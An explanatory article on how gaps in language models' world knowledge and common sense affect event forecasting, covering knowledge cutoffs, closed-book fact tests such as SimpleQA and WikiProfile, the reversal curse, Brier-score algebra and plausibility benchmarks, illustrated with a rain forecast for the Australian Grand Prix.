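# Gaps in the world knowledge and common sense of language models that forecast events

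## The facts a forecast depends on

Researchers use language models to forecast events by asking them, for example, whether a company takeover will close or who will become a country's next prime minister. The model gives an answer and a probability. Its forecast depends partly on news and partly on background facts that news articles seldom state, such as which city hosts a race or which season April falls in south of the equator. A model that lacks one of those facts can misjudge an event even when its prompt includes the latest news.

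### What pretraining stores

Developers build a language model in stages, and the first is pretraining. A training program feeds the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. The program repeats this over a very large body of text. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, puts the usual amount at roughly 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens for the models of that time.

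Language models learn facts during training because facts help them predict text. A model predicts the continuation of "Dante was born in" better if its weights favor "Florence". The facts a model can produce from its weights alone, with no document or search tool, are its parametric knowledge. This knowledge is patchier than an encyclopedia because the model learns from particular wordings rather than entries. Chang and Bergen describe early models that completed a fact correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in a paraphrase. In another experiment in their survey, seeing "A robin is a bird" during pretraining did not make a model more likely to complete a sentence with the fact that robins can fly. Those models were tiny by today's standards, but the experiment shows that a model may not connect two facts even if both appear in its training text.

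A language model's weights stop changing when training ends. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that anything that happens after the last date in the training text is in the future for the model. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's reference page for a model released on September 1, 2026, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026, meaning the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The same page lists February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic still offers, so the cutoffs of two models from one company can be sixteen months apart.

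A model's knowledge cutoff is often only approximate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, states no cutoff for its V3.1 model. When asked, the model gives October 2023, while *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating cutoffs, estimates July 2024. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model answered that it had no information on events from November 2023 onward, in line with its documented October cutoff. But when the researchers added an instruction that placed the cutoff in November, it described the November 15 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. They acknowledge that the model may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit in October. They advise treating only the release date as a firm limit.

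### A question about rain in Melbourne

A forecasting question needs context and rules for settling it. Each item in OpenForesight, Chandak and colleagues' set of about 52,000 questions written from news articles, contains the question, a short background, resolution criteria and the answer. The resolution criteria specify the source that will settle the question, the deadline for settling it and the required form of the answer. One sample question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. The background mentions that parliament is due to vote, an official announcement from parliament settles the question, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

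A yes-or-no question in the same format might be "Will heavy rain disrupt the 2027 Australian Grand Prix?" The background would identify the event as a Formula One race. The criteria might count the race as disrupted if officials delay, stop or shorten it because of rain. The 2010 race began in light rain but ran its full 58 laps, so a question about "rain at the race" would have resolved differently from one about disruption.

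Nothing in this question mentions a city, a climate or a season, and a sensible forecast needs all of them. It has to supply three world-knowledge links, a world-knowledge link being a stable fact that joins two things:

- event to city: the Australian Grand Prix takes place in Melbourne, at the Albert Park circuit;
- city to climate: Melbourne has changeable weather, with rain in every month of the year;
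- date to season: early April is autumn there, because Australia lies in the southern hemisphere.

Each link depends on the one before it, so an early error spoils what follows. A model might easily place the race in Adelaide, because the city hosted the Formula One race from 1985 to 1995 and a good deal of text still connects the two. The model would then use true facts about Adelaide, which has long dry summers and is usually still fairly dry in early April. It would reason correctly from these facts to a low probability of disruption, but the forecast would be for the wrong city.

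A knowledge gap is a link or expectation that a question needs and the model fails to supply. The fact may never have entered the model's weights (a failure of encoding), or it may be there but not come out when the question calls for it (a failure of recall). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that, in tests of 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, the strongest models encode over 95% of the facts, and most of the remaining problems are in recall. Both failures affect a forecast in the same way. If a model needs to recall Melbourne but produces Adelaide, it forecasts the weather for the wrong city, even if "Melbourne" is somewhere in its weights.

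Errors of this kind appeared in the first large tests of forecasting from news text. *ForecastQA* (Jin, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) gave language models of the BERT generation, the small predecessors of today's systems, 10,392 questions about news events, along with articles published before each event. When asked who would host the 2020 Olympics, a model chose Hong Kong instead of Japan, which the researchers attributed to its not knowing that Tokyo is in Japan. They sampled 50 errors from their best system and attributed 32% to missing common sense or world knowledge. The sample is small and the models are long obsolete, so the percentage is only of historical interest. The problem still matters because a model may need such knowledge just to understand the evidence. For example, another question asked which country would drop Japan as a trading partner, and the relevant article described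 bad relations between "Seoul and Tokyo". A reader who doesn't know which countries those cities are in can't use the article to answer the question.

### News, expectations and unknowable outcomes

An error caused by missing news, such as a wrong race date, is easily blamed on a missing link. Formula One published its 2027 calendar in mid-September 2026, and Beer (2026), in *Melbourne rules itself out of 2027 F1 opener contention*, reported the organizers' statement that the date was "locked in" for April 1–4. A model whose training text ends in June 2026 could not have learned this. It would probably guess March, since the race opened the 2026 season, but The Queenslander's *Aussie GP loses season-launch honour, gains sprint race* (2026) reported that it will not open the next one. The wrong guess matters little here, because March is autumn in Melbourne too. Unlike a missing link, the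 date could not have been learned with certainty from any text before the cutoff. A model that gets the city wrong has failed on something its training could have taught it, because thirty years of text place the race in Melbourne.

A common-sense expectation is an unstated general rule about how events usually go. One such rule is that an event named after a country takes place in that country (there are exceptions). A model that knows nothing about motor racing can use this rule to place the Australian Grand Prix in Australia, but the rule doesn't identify the city. If the model guesses the city from another plausible rule, for instance that big international events go to the largest city or to the capital, it will answer Sydney or Canberra instead of Melbourne. A model with excellent common sense can still lack the link between an event and its city, because the link is a fact about that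 particular event and common-sense expectations are guesses about a whole class of events.

Nobody can know months ahead whether a storm will cross Albert Park on race day. Even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of Melbourne would give a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome they thought less likely would sometimes happen. Designers of forecasting tests try to preserve this uncertainty. Jin and colleagues had three people check each question, and discarded the 31% for which an educated guess was impossible or earlier articles settled the answer with certainty.

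The causes of real forecasting errors are hard to separate cleanly. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) examines the 100 worst errors of a version of GPT-4o trained to forecast whether announced takeovers will go through. GPT-5 assigned each error a main cause and attributed 60 to missing, stale or incorrect context. This category includes any relevant fact absent from the prompt, whether a recent vote or a long-standing rule. In one case, the model gave a 0.98 probability of completion to a deal that failed, and its prompt lacked the terms of the offer, including a requirement that two thirds of shares accept. A separate category covers deals that failed because of a shock nobody could plausibly have anticipated, such as a disease outbreak. GPT-5 was also given the outcome of each deal, which makes it easy to pick out one omitted fact as decisive.

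### How the Brier score grades a forecast

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

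Scoring conventions differ between papers, so their numbers are not always comparable. Jin and colleagues sum the squared differences over all the answer choices, so their scale runs from 0 to 2 and a yes-or-no forecast gets double the figure above. Chandak and colleagues reverse the sign to suit questions with free-form answers, so higher is better. A correct answer given with probability p scores 1 − (1 − p)², and a wrong one scores −p².

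One piece of algebra shows what a knowledge gap can do to the score. Let q be the true probability of the event, meaning the probability that a forecaster with all the information available on the day, and no errors of judgment, would give. The event happens with probability q, in which case the score is (1 − p)². It fails to happen with probability 1 − q, and the score is then p². The expected score is

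q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q.

Adding and subtracting q² turns the right-hand side into

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The second term depends only on the event, so no forecaster can reduce it with the information available that day.

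A missing link changes p but not q, so it can add only to the first term. Suppose, for illustration, that the true probability of disruption in the Grand Prix question is 0.6, and that the model answers 0.3 because it places the race in Adelaide instead of Melbourne. The unavoidable part of the expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the missing link adds (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09, for a total of 0.33.

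| Forecast | Score if rain disrupts the race | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (right city) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (no view) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 (wrong city) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

In this illustration, using the wrong city does more harm than having no view. A model that answered 0.5 because it did not know where the race was held would score only 0.01 worse on average than the well-informed forecaster. However, it stays dry four times in ten, and then the wrong-city forecast gets the best score of the three. The score on a single question is mostly luck. It would take about 43 independent questions like this one for the average difference between the first and last rows to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

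The decomposition separates out only the error that comes from the unknowable outcome. Missing news also moves p away from q, and so does poor judgment, even in a model that has every fact it needs. These errors all go into the first term along with those from knowledge gaps, and they may cancel out. A model that overrates the chance of rain everywhere, and also puts the race in a dry city, might arrive at 0.6 by accident. The score alone, high or low, therefore does not show whether a model has a knowledge gap.

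### Why nobody notices

A language model always produces a next token, because it assigns a probability to every possible token at each position, whereas a database with no entry for the race returns nothing. Chang and Bergen observed that models write fluent, coherent text but remain prone to making false statements in it. Developers train current models to say when they don't know something, but a forecasting question requires a number, and the model can supply one whether or not it has the city right.

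A model's explanation exposes a factual error only to a reader who already knows the fact. "Early April in Adelaide is usually dry, so 0.3" reads as careful reasoning to anyone who doesn't know that the race is in Melbourne. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* reports a similar problem with failed takeovers, where the model's reasoning was coherent given its prompt, but the prompt lacked one fact that would have reversed the conclusion. Many forecasting tests record only the final probability, so they can't distinguish a 0.3 based on Adelaide's weather from a 0.3 based on Melbourne's. The surest way to check whether the model knows where the race takes place is to ask it.

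## Testing whether a model knows a fact

In a closed-book test, a language model answers questions without documents or a search tool, so its answers must come from its weights. For example, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of facts on which reputable sources disagree, prompts the model to answer "using only your own training-time knowledge". Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then checks each reply against verified answers. Closed-book tests take several forms, and in all of them a model can give the right answer without knowing the fact, or the wrong one despite having stored it.

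### Asking for the host city

The simplest test is a short-answer question, such as "Which city hosts the Australian Grand Prix?" A model that answers "Melbourne" may know the fact or may have guessed from the five or so Australian cities big enough to be plausible. Asking repeatedly helps tell these cases apart, because a model that is guessing tends to vary its answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked models the same questions 100 times each and found that the answers a model gave more often were more likely to be correct. But repetition won't reveal a guess if the model guesses Melbourne every time, perhaps because it associates the city with big sporting events in general.

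Vague wording can also lead a grader to reject a true answer. If the question is "Where does the Australian Grand Prix take place?", then "Albert Park" and "Australia" are both true, but a grader expecting "Melbourne" may reject them. Wei and colleagues therefore told their question writers to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". They also banned questions whose answers could change, which rules out this one, because the race moved from Adelaide to Melbourne and could move again. An acceptable version would be "Which city hosted the 2010 Australian Grand Prix?" But a forecaster needs to know the current host, and a model could answer correctly about 2010 and still put the 2027 race in the wrong city.

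The options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the answer. If a question asks where the Australian Grand Prix is held and the options are Melbourne, Monza, Silverstone and Suzuka, the model needs to know only that Melbourne is in Australia. Melbourne, Adelaide, Sydney and Brisbane would be a fairer set, although a random guess would still be right one time in four. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 70% implies that it knows 60%. If it can rule out two of the options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its score is k + (1 − k)/2, and the same 70% implies that it knows only 40%. The tester usually can't tell which case applies.

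A tester can also check whether a model knows a fact without asking it a question. The tester compares the probability the model gives to a true sentence, such as "The Australian Grand Prix takes place in Melbourne", with the probability it gives to a false one that ends in "Sydney" instead. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so only the last word affects this comparison. The method works even on a model that has had only pretraining and doesn't yet answer questions reliably.

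The weakness of comparing a true sentence with a false one is that common words get high probabilities whatever the subject. For example, a model might fail the test by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.35 and "Melbourne" 0.30 as the site of the Australian Grand Prix. After a neutral opening, "The event takes place in", the same model might give "Sydney" 0.05 and "Melbourne" 0.02. Mentioning the Grand Prix has then multiplied the probability of "Sydney" by 7 and that of "Melbourne" by 15, so the weights do contain some link between the race and Melbourne. A tester who corrects for word frequency would pass this model, even though it would still name Sydney more often than Melbourne. The choice of false sentence also matters, because almost any model will favor Melbourne over Reykjavik. Researchers also use paired sentences to test common-sense expectations, where plausibility matters more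 than any single fact.

Early tests used simple versions of these methods. LAMA (Petroni et al., 2019) gave models sentences with a missing word to fill in, and PopQA (Mallen et al., 2023) asked short questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Researchers now also ask closed-book questions about past events, for example to see whether a model remembers how a prediction market resolved.

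### SimpleQA and its scores

The standard short-answer test of recent years is SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI. It contains 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The writer of each question had to support the answer with a web page, and the team kept the question only if a second person independently gave the same answer. The writers also discarded any question that four OpenAI models all answered correctly. The test is therefore deliberately hard, and a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model knows only half the facts people ordinarily ask about. A third person later answered 1,000 of the questions, and the team estimated from the disagreements that about 3% were faulty, for instance because reputable sources gave different dates.

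A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that names the right footballer but adds that another player may also have scored counts as incorrect, even if it is hedged. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% incorrectly, and it almost never declined. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and declined to answer 35%. The two models' summary scores were close, at 38.4 and 35.0, despite the large difference in how often they declined.

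That summary score, known as the F-score, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions attempted. If c is the first share and a is the share of questions attempted, the second is c/a and the formula simplifies to

F = 2c / (1 + a).

The formula rewards guessing. A guess with probability q of being right raises the expected score whenever q is more than half the current score, so a model with a score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest an alternative that deducts p points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if q exceeds p/(1 + p), which is 90% when p is 9.

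The original question set had other faults. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 of the questions asked about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates and questions with conflicting sources, balanced the topics and cut the set to 1,000. They also replaced single numbers in the answer key with acceptable ranges. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%, so some of its apparent errors were due to strict marking. They then dropped the easiest remaining questions to leave room for improvement, which lowered the score to 55.6%.

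Scores rose quickly after that. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 0.57 on a different closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The model has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. The test's public questions cover 41 academic and economic topics, and its score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as zero. Mythos 5.1 therefore answered between 57% and 78.5% of the questions correctly, depending on how often it declined. It declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right and more wrong answers, so their net scores were almost the same. Its score can't be compared with Gemini's 72.1%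 because the two tests use different questions and scoring.

Even on identical questions, a model's score depends on how readily it answers. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group's page on its own runs of the test, reports that when models were given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 the group began adding an instruction that opens "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. The average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%, and the group retired its older scores.

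Forcing a model to guess is probably the better test for forecasting, because a forecasting model also has to answer questions it might otherwise decline. But more lucky guesses then count toward the score. Epoch AI also suspects that the test questions leaked into the training data of Qwen3-Max-Instruct, in which case its score partly reflects memory of the test.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot produce

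A model can get a SimpleQA question wrong because it hasn't encoded the fact or because it can't recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a paper from Google Research and the Technion, separates the two causes by testing each fact with ten questions instead of one.

The team's test, WikiProfile, uses the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, since developers very likely include Wikipedia in pretraining. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out names, dates and other items that the preceding text narrows down to one answer without making it obvious. It then writes questions about each item and tries to answer them using Google Search. The team discards a fact if any question about it is ambiguous. After this filtering and a manual check of the questions that strong models failed, 2,150 facts remain.

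One of them concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of the group Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, a model receives the Wikipedia text up to the word "bassist" and is asked to continue it. A second version keeps the earlier text but ends by asking for the bassist's name. The model responds eight times to each version, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of its gradable responses to either version are correct. For the Grand Prix, the model would receive the opening of the race's Wikipedia article, cut off just before the name of the city.

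To test knowledge, the team takes the Wikipedia text away and asks four closed-book questions. Two ask for the bassist, in formal and conversational wording, and two ask for the band. A model knows the fact, in the team's sense, only if it gets more than half of its responses right on every one of the four. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these. The team also runs the knowledge questions with thinking, which means that the model writes out intermediate text before it answers. The combinations give five "knowledge profiles":

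| Profile | Reproduces the fact in its Wikipedia context | Answers the closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

The study covered nine commercial models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and four sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The strongest models encode 95–98% of the facts, but they fail to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without thinking, and they still fail to recall 11–12% with thinking. Recall failures make up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

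Some of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model that passed each question with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, would pass all four only 66% of the time, so about a third of the facts it encodes would not count as known. Real results are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller. GPT-5 passes even the easier questions, which follow the order of the source text, for only 82.9% of the facts it encodes.

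The team's 104 statistical comparisons between formal and conversational phrasings, however, found no significant effect on overall performance, though wording could still matter for particular facts. In the early models that Chang and Bergen describe, by contrast, a paraphrase could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers, and was also one of the models tested. This could have biased the results, but GPT-5 gave the same grades 98.2% of the time.

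The 95–98% figure applies to Wikipedia facts that don't change over time and that the team chose partly because models were likely to have stored them. Many links that forecasts need are facts of this kind, but others, such as the rules for certifying a provincial election, often are not, and nothing in the study suggests that models encode 95% of those.

### Asking in the other direction

Half of the knowledge questions reverse the order of the source text. In an article about the Australian Grand Prix, the event appears before the city, so "Which city hosts the Australian Grand Prix?" is a direct question and "Which Formula One race takes place in Melbourne?" is a reverse one. The reverse question has to include "Formula One" because Melbourne hosts many other events. A model may answer the direct question correctly but not the reverse one.

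Forecasting questions can require recall in either direction. To forecast rain at the Grand Prix, a model has to recall the host city from the event. To answer "Will Melbourne's hotels be more than 90% full on April 3, 2027?", it has to start from the city and recall the event that will fill the hotels. A model can easily miss the event, because it can produce a reasonable-looking estimate from ordinary occupancy figures.

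Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the training sentences described invented celebrities, with names and descriptions paired at random so that the models could not have learned the answers in pretraining. Some celebrities appeared only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others only with the description first. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argued that training on the entire internet would not remove the problem because of Zipf's law, under which a few words or names tend to account for most mentions and the great majority appear rarely. A fact that appears only a few times may never appear in both orders.

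In the 2026 data, the problem is smaller but still present. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 12 of the 13 models recall fewer facts on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalls 74% on reverse questions and 82.9% on direct ones. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions are easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The paper concludes that models store the association in both directions and have trouble only in producing the answer. This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve the models, but it helps less with the hotel question, where a model must recall "Australian Grand Prix" without seeing it as an option.

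### What thinking recovers

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, models trained to think before answering recover 40–65% of the facts that they have encoded but can't recall directly. The gains are largest where direct recall is weakest. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalls 20.1 percentage points more of the encoded facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages, compared with 11.3 points more for the most-read fifth. Thinking also narrows GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

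The team found that models gave correct answers more consistently when they thought. This is evidence against one possible reason for the improvement, that thinking only makes the answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often among the eight. Greater variety would make the models give correct answers less consistently.

Thinking might also let the model work out the answer from other facts. In the team's example, a model that has never stored the venue of Oasis's first concert could reason that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Such reasoning probably doesn't account for most of the gains, because thinking recovers only 5–20% of the facts that the model has not encoded.

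The team prefers the explanation that the intermediate text makes the stored answer easier to reach. A model that fails to name the host city immediately might first write that the race uses a street circuit around a lake in Albert Park, which makes "Melbourne" a very probable next word. The team concedes that its evidence doesn't fully rule out reasoning as the explanation, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work it out.

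Each WikiProfile question is directly about the fact it tests, but a model making a forecast has to work out which facts it needs. To estimate the chance of rain at the Grand Prix, for example, it has to think to ask where the race takes place. If it considers only how often rain disrupts Formula One races in general, it won't use the stored fact about Melbourne. The 40–65% recovery rate therefore probably overstates how much thinking helps with forecasts.

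### Does a correct answer with hints show storage?

The claim that models store nearly all these facts depends on tests that give the model a lot of help, and that help may be enough to produce the answer on its own. For example, if an article describes a street circuit around a lake in the capital of the state of Victoria and stops just before naming the city, a model that has never learned where the Grand Prix takes place could still write "Melbourne". Stronger models make better use of such clues, so encoding scores would rise towards 100% even if stronger models had stored no more facts than weaker ones.

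The same objection applies to multiple-choice questions. The main worry is partial knowledge rather than blind guessing. A model choosing at random among four options would get more than half of eight responses right less than 3% of the time, but a model that could rule out two options and chose at random between the others would do so 36% of the time. Recognizing "Australian Grand Prix" in a list may require only a loose association between Melbourne and motor racing.

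The team selected facts that are hard to guess from the preceding text and didn't let models think during the encoding tests, which limits how much the models can deduce. The results on thinking are stronger evidence against the concern that "encoded" only means "easy to guess from the article". If it did, the label should lose most of its predictive power on the recall questions, which don't include the Wikipedia text. Yet on those questions, thinking recovers 40–65% of the missed facts that count as encoded and at most 20% of those that don't.

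This reply works for the facts as a group but not for each one. Some facts may be easy to guess both from the article and from the question alone, and they would inflate both the encoding score and the recovery rate. A more direct check would run the completion task on articles about events after a model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have stored those facts, so its success rate would measure how often it can guess from context.

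The objection therefore applies most strongly to the 11–12% of facts that the strongest models fail to recall even with thinking. The team classes most of these as stored, but the only evidence is that the models can reproduce them when given the article, and some may be missing altogether. The objection is much weaker for the facts that thinking recovers, because the models answer all four questions about them, in both directions, without the article.

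## Common-sense expectations about events

It is common sense to expect an event named after a country to take place there, but a forecaster must already know the host city or look it up. The expectation holds for most such events and fails for a few, so a forecaster who relies on it needs a rough idea of how often it fails.

Expectations may also be harder to learn from text, because people write much more about what surprises them than about what everybody knows. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, call this reporting bias and point out that text under-represents facts anyone can see, such as the usual color of bananas. The same bias could affect forecasts of rain at a Grand Prix. Newspapers write at length about a race stopped by a storm and say little about the weather at other races, so a model trained on those reports could overestimate how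 often storms stop races.

### When the usual rule fails

Formula One ran the San Marino Grand Prix 26 times between 1981 and 2006, always at Imola, in Italy. Italy already had an Italian Grand Prix at Monza, so the Imola race took its name from the small independent state nearby. A motorcycle race with almost the same name has also always taken place in Italy. Its current circuit, Misano, is due to host it until at least 2031, so a forecaster could still get a live question about a Grand Prix held outside the country it is named after.

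A similar rule is that Olympic events take place in or near the host city. But surfing at the Paris 2024 Games was held at Teahupo'o, a village on Tahiti in French Polynesia, nearly 10,000 miles from the other venues according to CBS News' *Some Olympic competitors will be 10,000 miles from Paris* (2024). A model that put the surfing on France's Atlantic coast would get the hemisphere and season wrong, and the local time wrong by twelve hours. A final held on a Tahitian afternoon falls on the next day in Paris, which could change the answer to a question with a deadline. The forecast should also depend on the Pacific swell, which the world's best surfers monitor from April to October, according to Tulloch's *Top facts about the Olympic surfing venue at Teahupo'o, Tahiti*.

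Following the rule causes larger errors on some questions than on others. Imola is within 100 kilometers of San Marino, so a rain forecast for the wrong one would often be nearly right. But whether the authorities will cancel the race depends on Italian officials, not San Marino's government.

A forecaster needs to know both the rule and its exceptions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 95 events in 100 follow a host-place rule, and that some outcome has a probability of 0.2 when the event is where the rule predicts and 0.7 when it is elsewhere. A forecaster who knows the rule but none of the exceptions should answer 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.225. This adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score on each ordinary event and about 0.23 on each exception, for an average of 0.012. A forecaster who has memorized the five exceptions but doesn't know the rule might answer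 0.45 for everything else. That adds 0.0625 on each ordinary event, or 0.059 on average. Over many questions, not knowing the rule therefore adds about five times as much to the score as not knowing the exceptions, but knowing only the rule does almost nothing to prevent a large error on the question about Tahiti.

### Possible, likely and unlikely events

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) used paired sentences to test five now-obsolete models that had received only pretraining: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT. In the main test, each pair described an event with its two participants in either order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A model passes if it gives the sensible version the higher probability, and random guessing scores 0.5. Both versions contain the same words, so a model can't pass merely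 by giving common words higher probability.

Some swaps describe an impossible event, and others only an unlikely one, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. The team also used two smaller variations. One replaced the object of the sentence, and the other used roles that people found very easy to judge.

| What separates the two sentences | Example of the sensible and the odd version | Average of five models | People |
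|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Typical or untypical object | The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Likely or unlikely roles, easy for people | The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Likely or unlikely roles | The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 0.78 | 0.95 |

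If a model guesses at random on the pairs it can't judge, a score of 0.96 implies that it can judge 92% of all pairs, and a score of 0.78 only 56%. In a wider comparison of seven models, scores on the nanny type of pair rose steadily with size, but the largest model, the 30-billion-parameter MPT, reached only 0.84. The human score of 1.00 in the first row was nearly guaranteed, because the team kept only participants who rated the possible sentences at least one point higher than the impossible ones on a seven-point scale. The human score of 0.95 in the last row comes from pairs that weren't used in this selection.

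Forecasting depends on telling likely events from unlikely ones, because both outcomes of a typical yes-or-no question are possible. A model that knows only that a takeover might close or might fail has no reason to give a probability other than 0.5. To do better, it must know that announced takeovers usually close, and roughly how often.

Even a perfect score on the nanny pairs would not show that a model can judge how much more likely one event is than the other, because a model passes a pair whether it gives the likely sentence twice the probability of the unlikely one or a thousand times. Kauf and colleagues also found that features such as sentence length and word frequency strongly influenced the models' scores, and that the scores of plausible and implausible sentences overlapped heavily, while people's ratings of the same sentences overlapped little.

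### Words that suit the topic

A word that fits the topic can make an impossible event look probable to a model. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 pretrained models, from families that include Llama 3 and Gemma 2. In one pair of sentences, a car gets a parking ticket either from an explorer, which is odd but possible, or from a brake, which is impossible. On pairs like this, the models gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time, probably because "brake" often appears near "car" in text and "explorer" does not. The models did much better when the possible event was typical and the impossible word was unrelated to the topic.

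Michaelov and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. On the hardest pairs, no size of Pythia rose above chance at any stage, although scores on the other pairs improved. They concluded that larger models and more training text may not fix the problem and could make it worse. However, Pythia's largest model has only 12 billion parameters, and the English test has only 154 pairs of each type, all about lifeless objects doing things only a living agent can do. A current chat model would almost certainly answer correctly if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket. In forecasting, a model might make a subtler version of this error and overrate an outcome because its words are closely associated with those in the question.

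The models' internal states contain information about how plausible events are that their sentence probabilities don't capture. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, gave models pairs of sentences from different categories, such as chilling a drink with ice and chilling it with fire. For each pair, they subtracted one sentence's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) from the other's, then averaged the differences over many pairs. The average is a direction that separates probable events from impossible ones. They built similar directions for the other categories and used them to classify new sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did as well as sentence probabilities or better, sometimes by a wide margin.

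One comparison used the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to predict what share of people would call an event possible. Only 5% of people thought that someone could be about to "clean a cloud". The estimate from the model's internal directions was 9%, and the estimate from the sentence's probability was 57%. The researchers had fitted both estimates to people's answers about other sentences, so the 9% did not come from the model alone. In a separate analysis of one model's training, the direction that separates probable from impossible events became reliable before the one that separates probable from improbable events, which is the distinction forecasters need.

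These results resemble the gap between the facts a model encodes and the facts it can recall. A model may score poorly on paired sentences because it lacks the expectation, or because sentence probabilities are a poor way to elicit it.

### Guessing without the question

In multiple-choice tests of common sense, as in those of facts, the options can give away the answer. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022) measured this on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, using four well-known benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to a short story; in PIQA, the better way to do a practical task; in Social IQa, a person's likely reaction to a situation; and in WinoGrande, which of two things a sentence refers to.

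As a control, the team hid the question and let the model choose the option it gave the highest probability. If the options contain no clues, the model should do no better than random guessing.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only | Question and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA | 50.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande | 50.0% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

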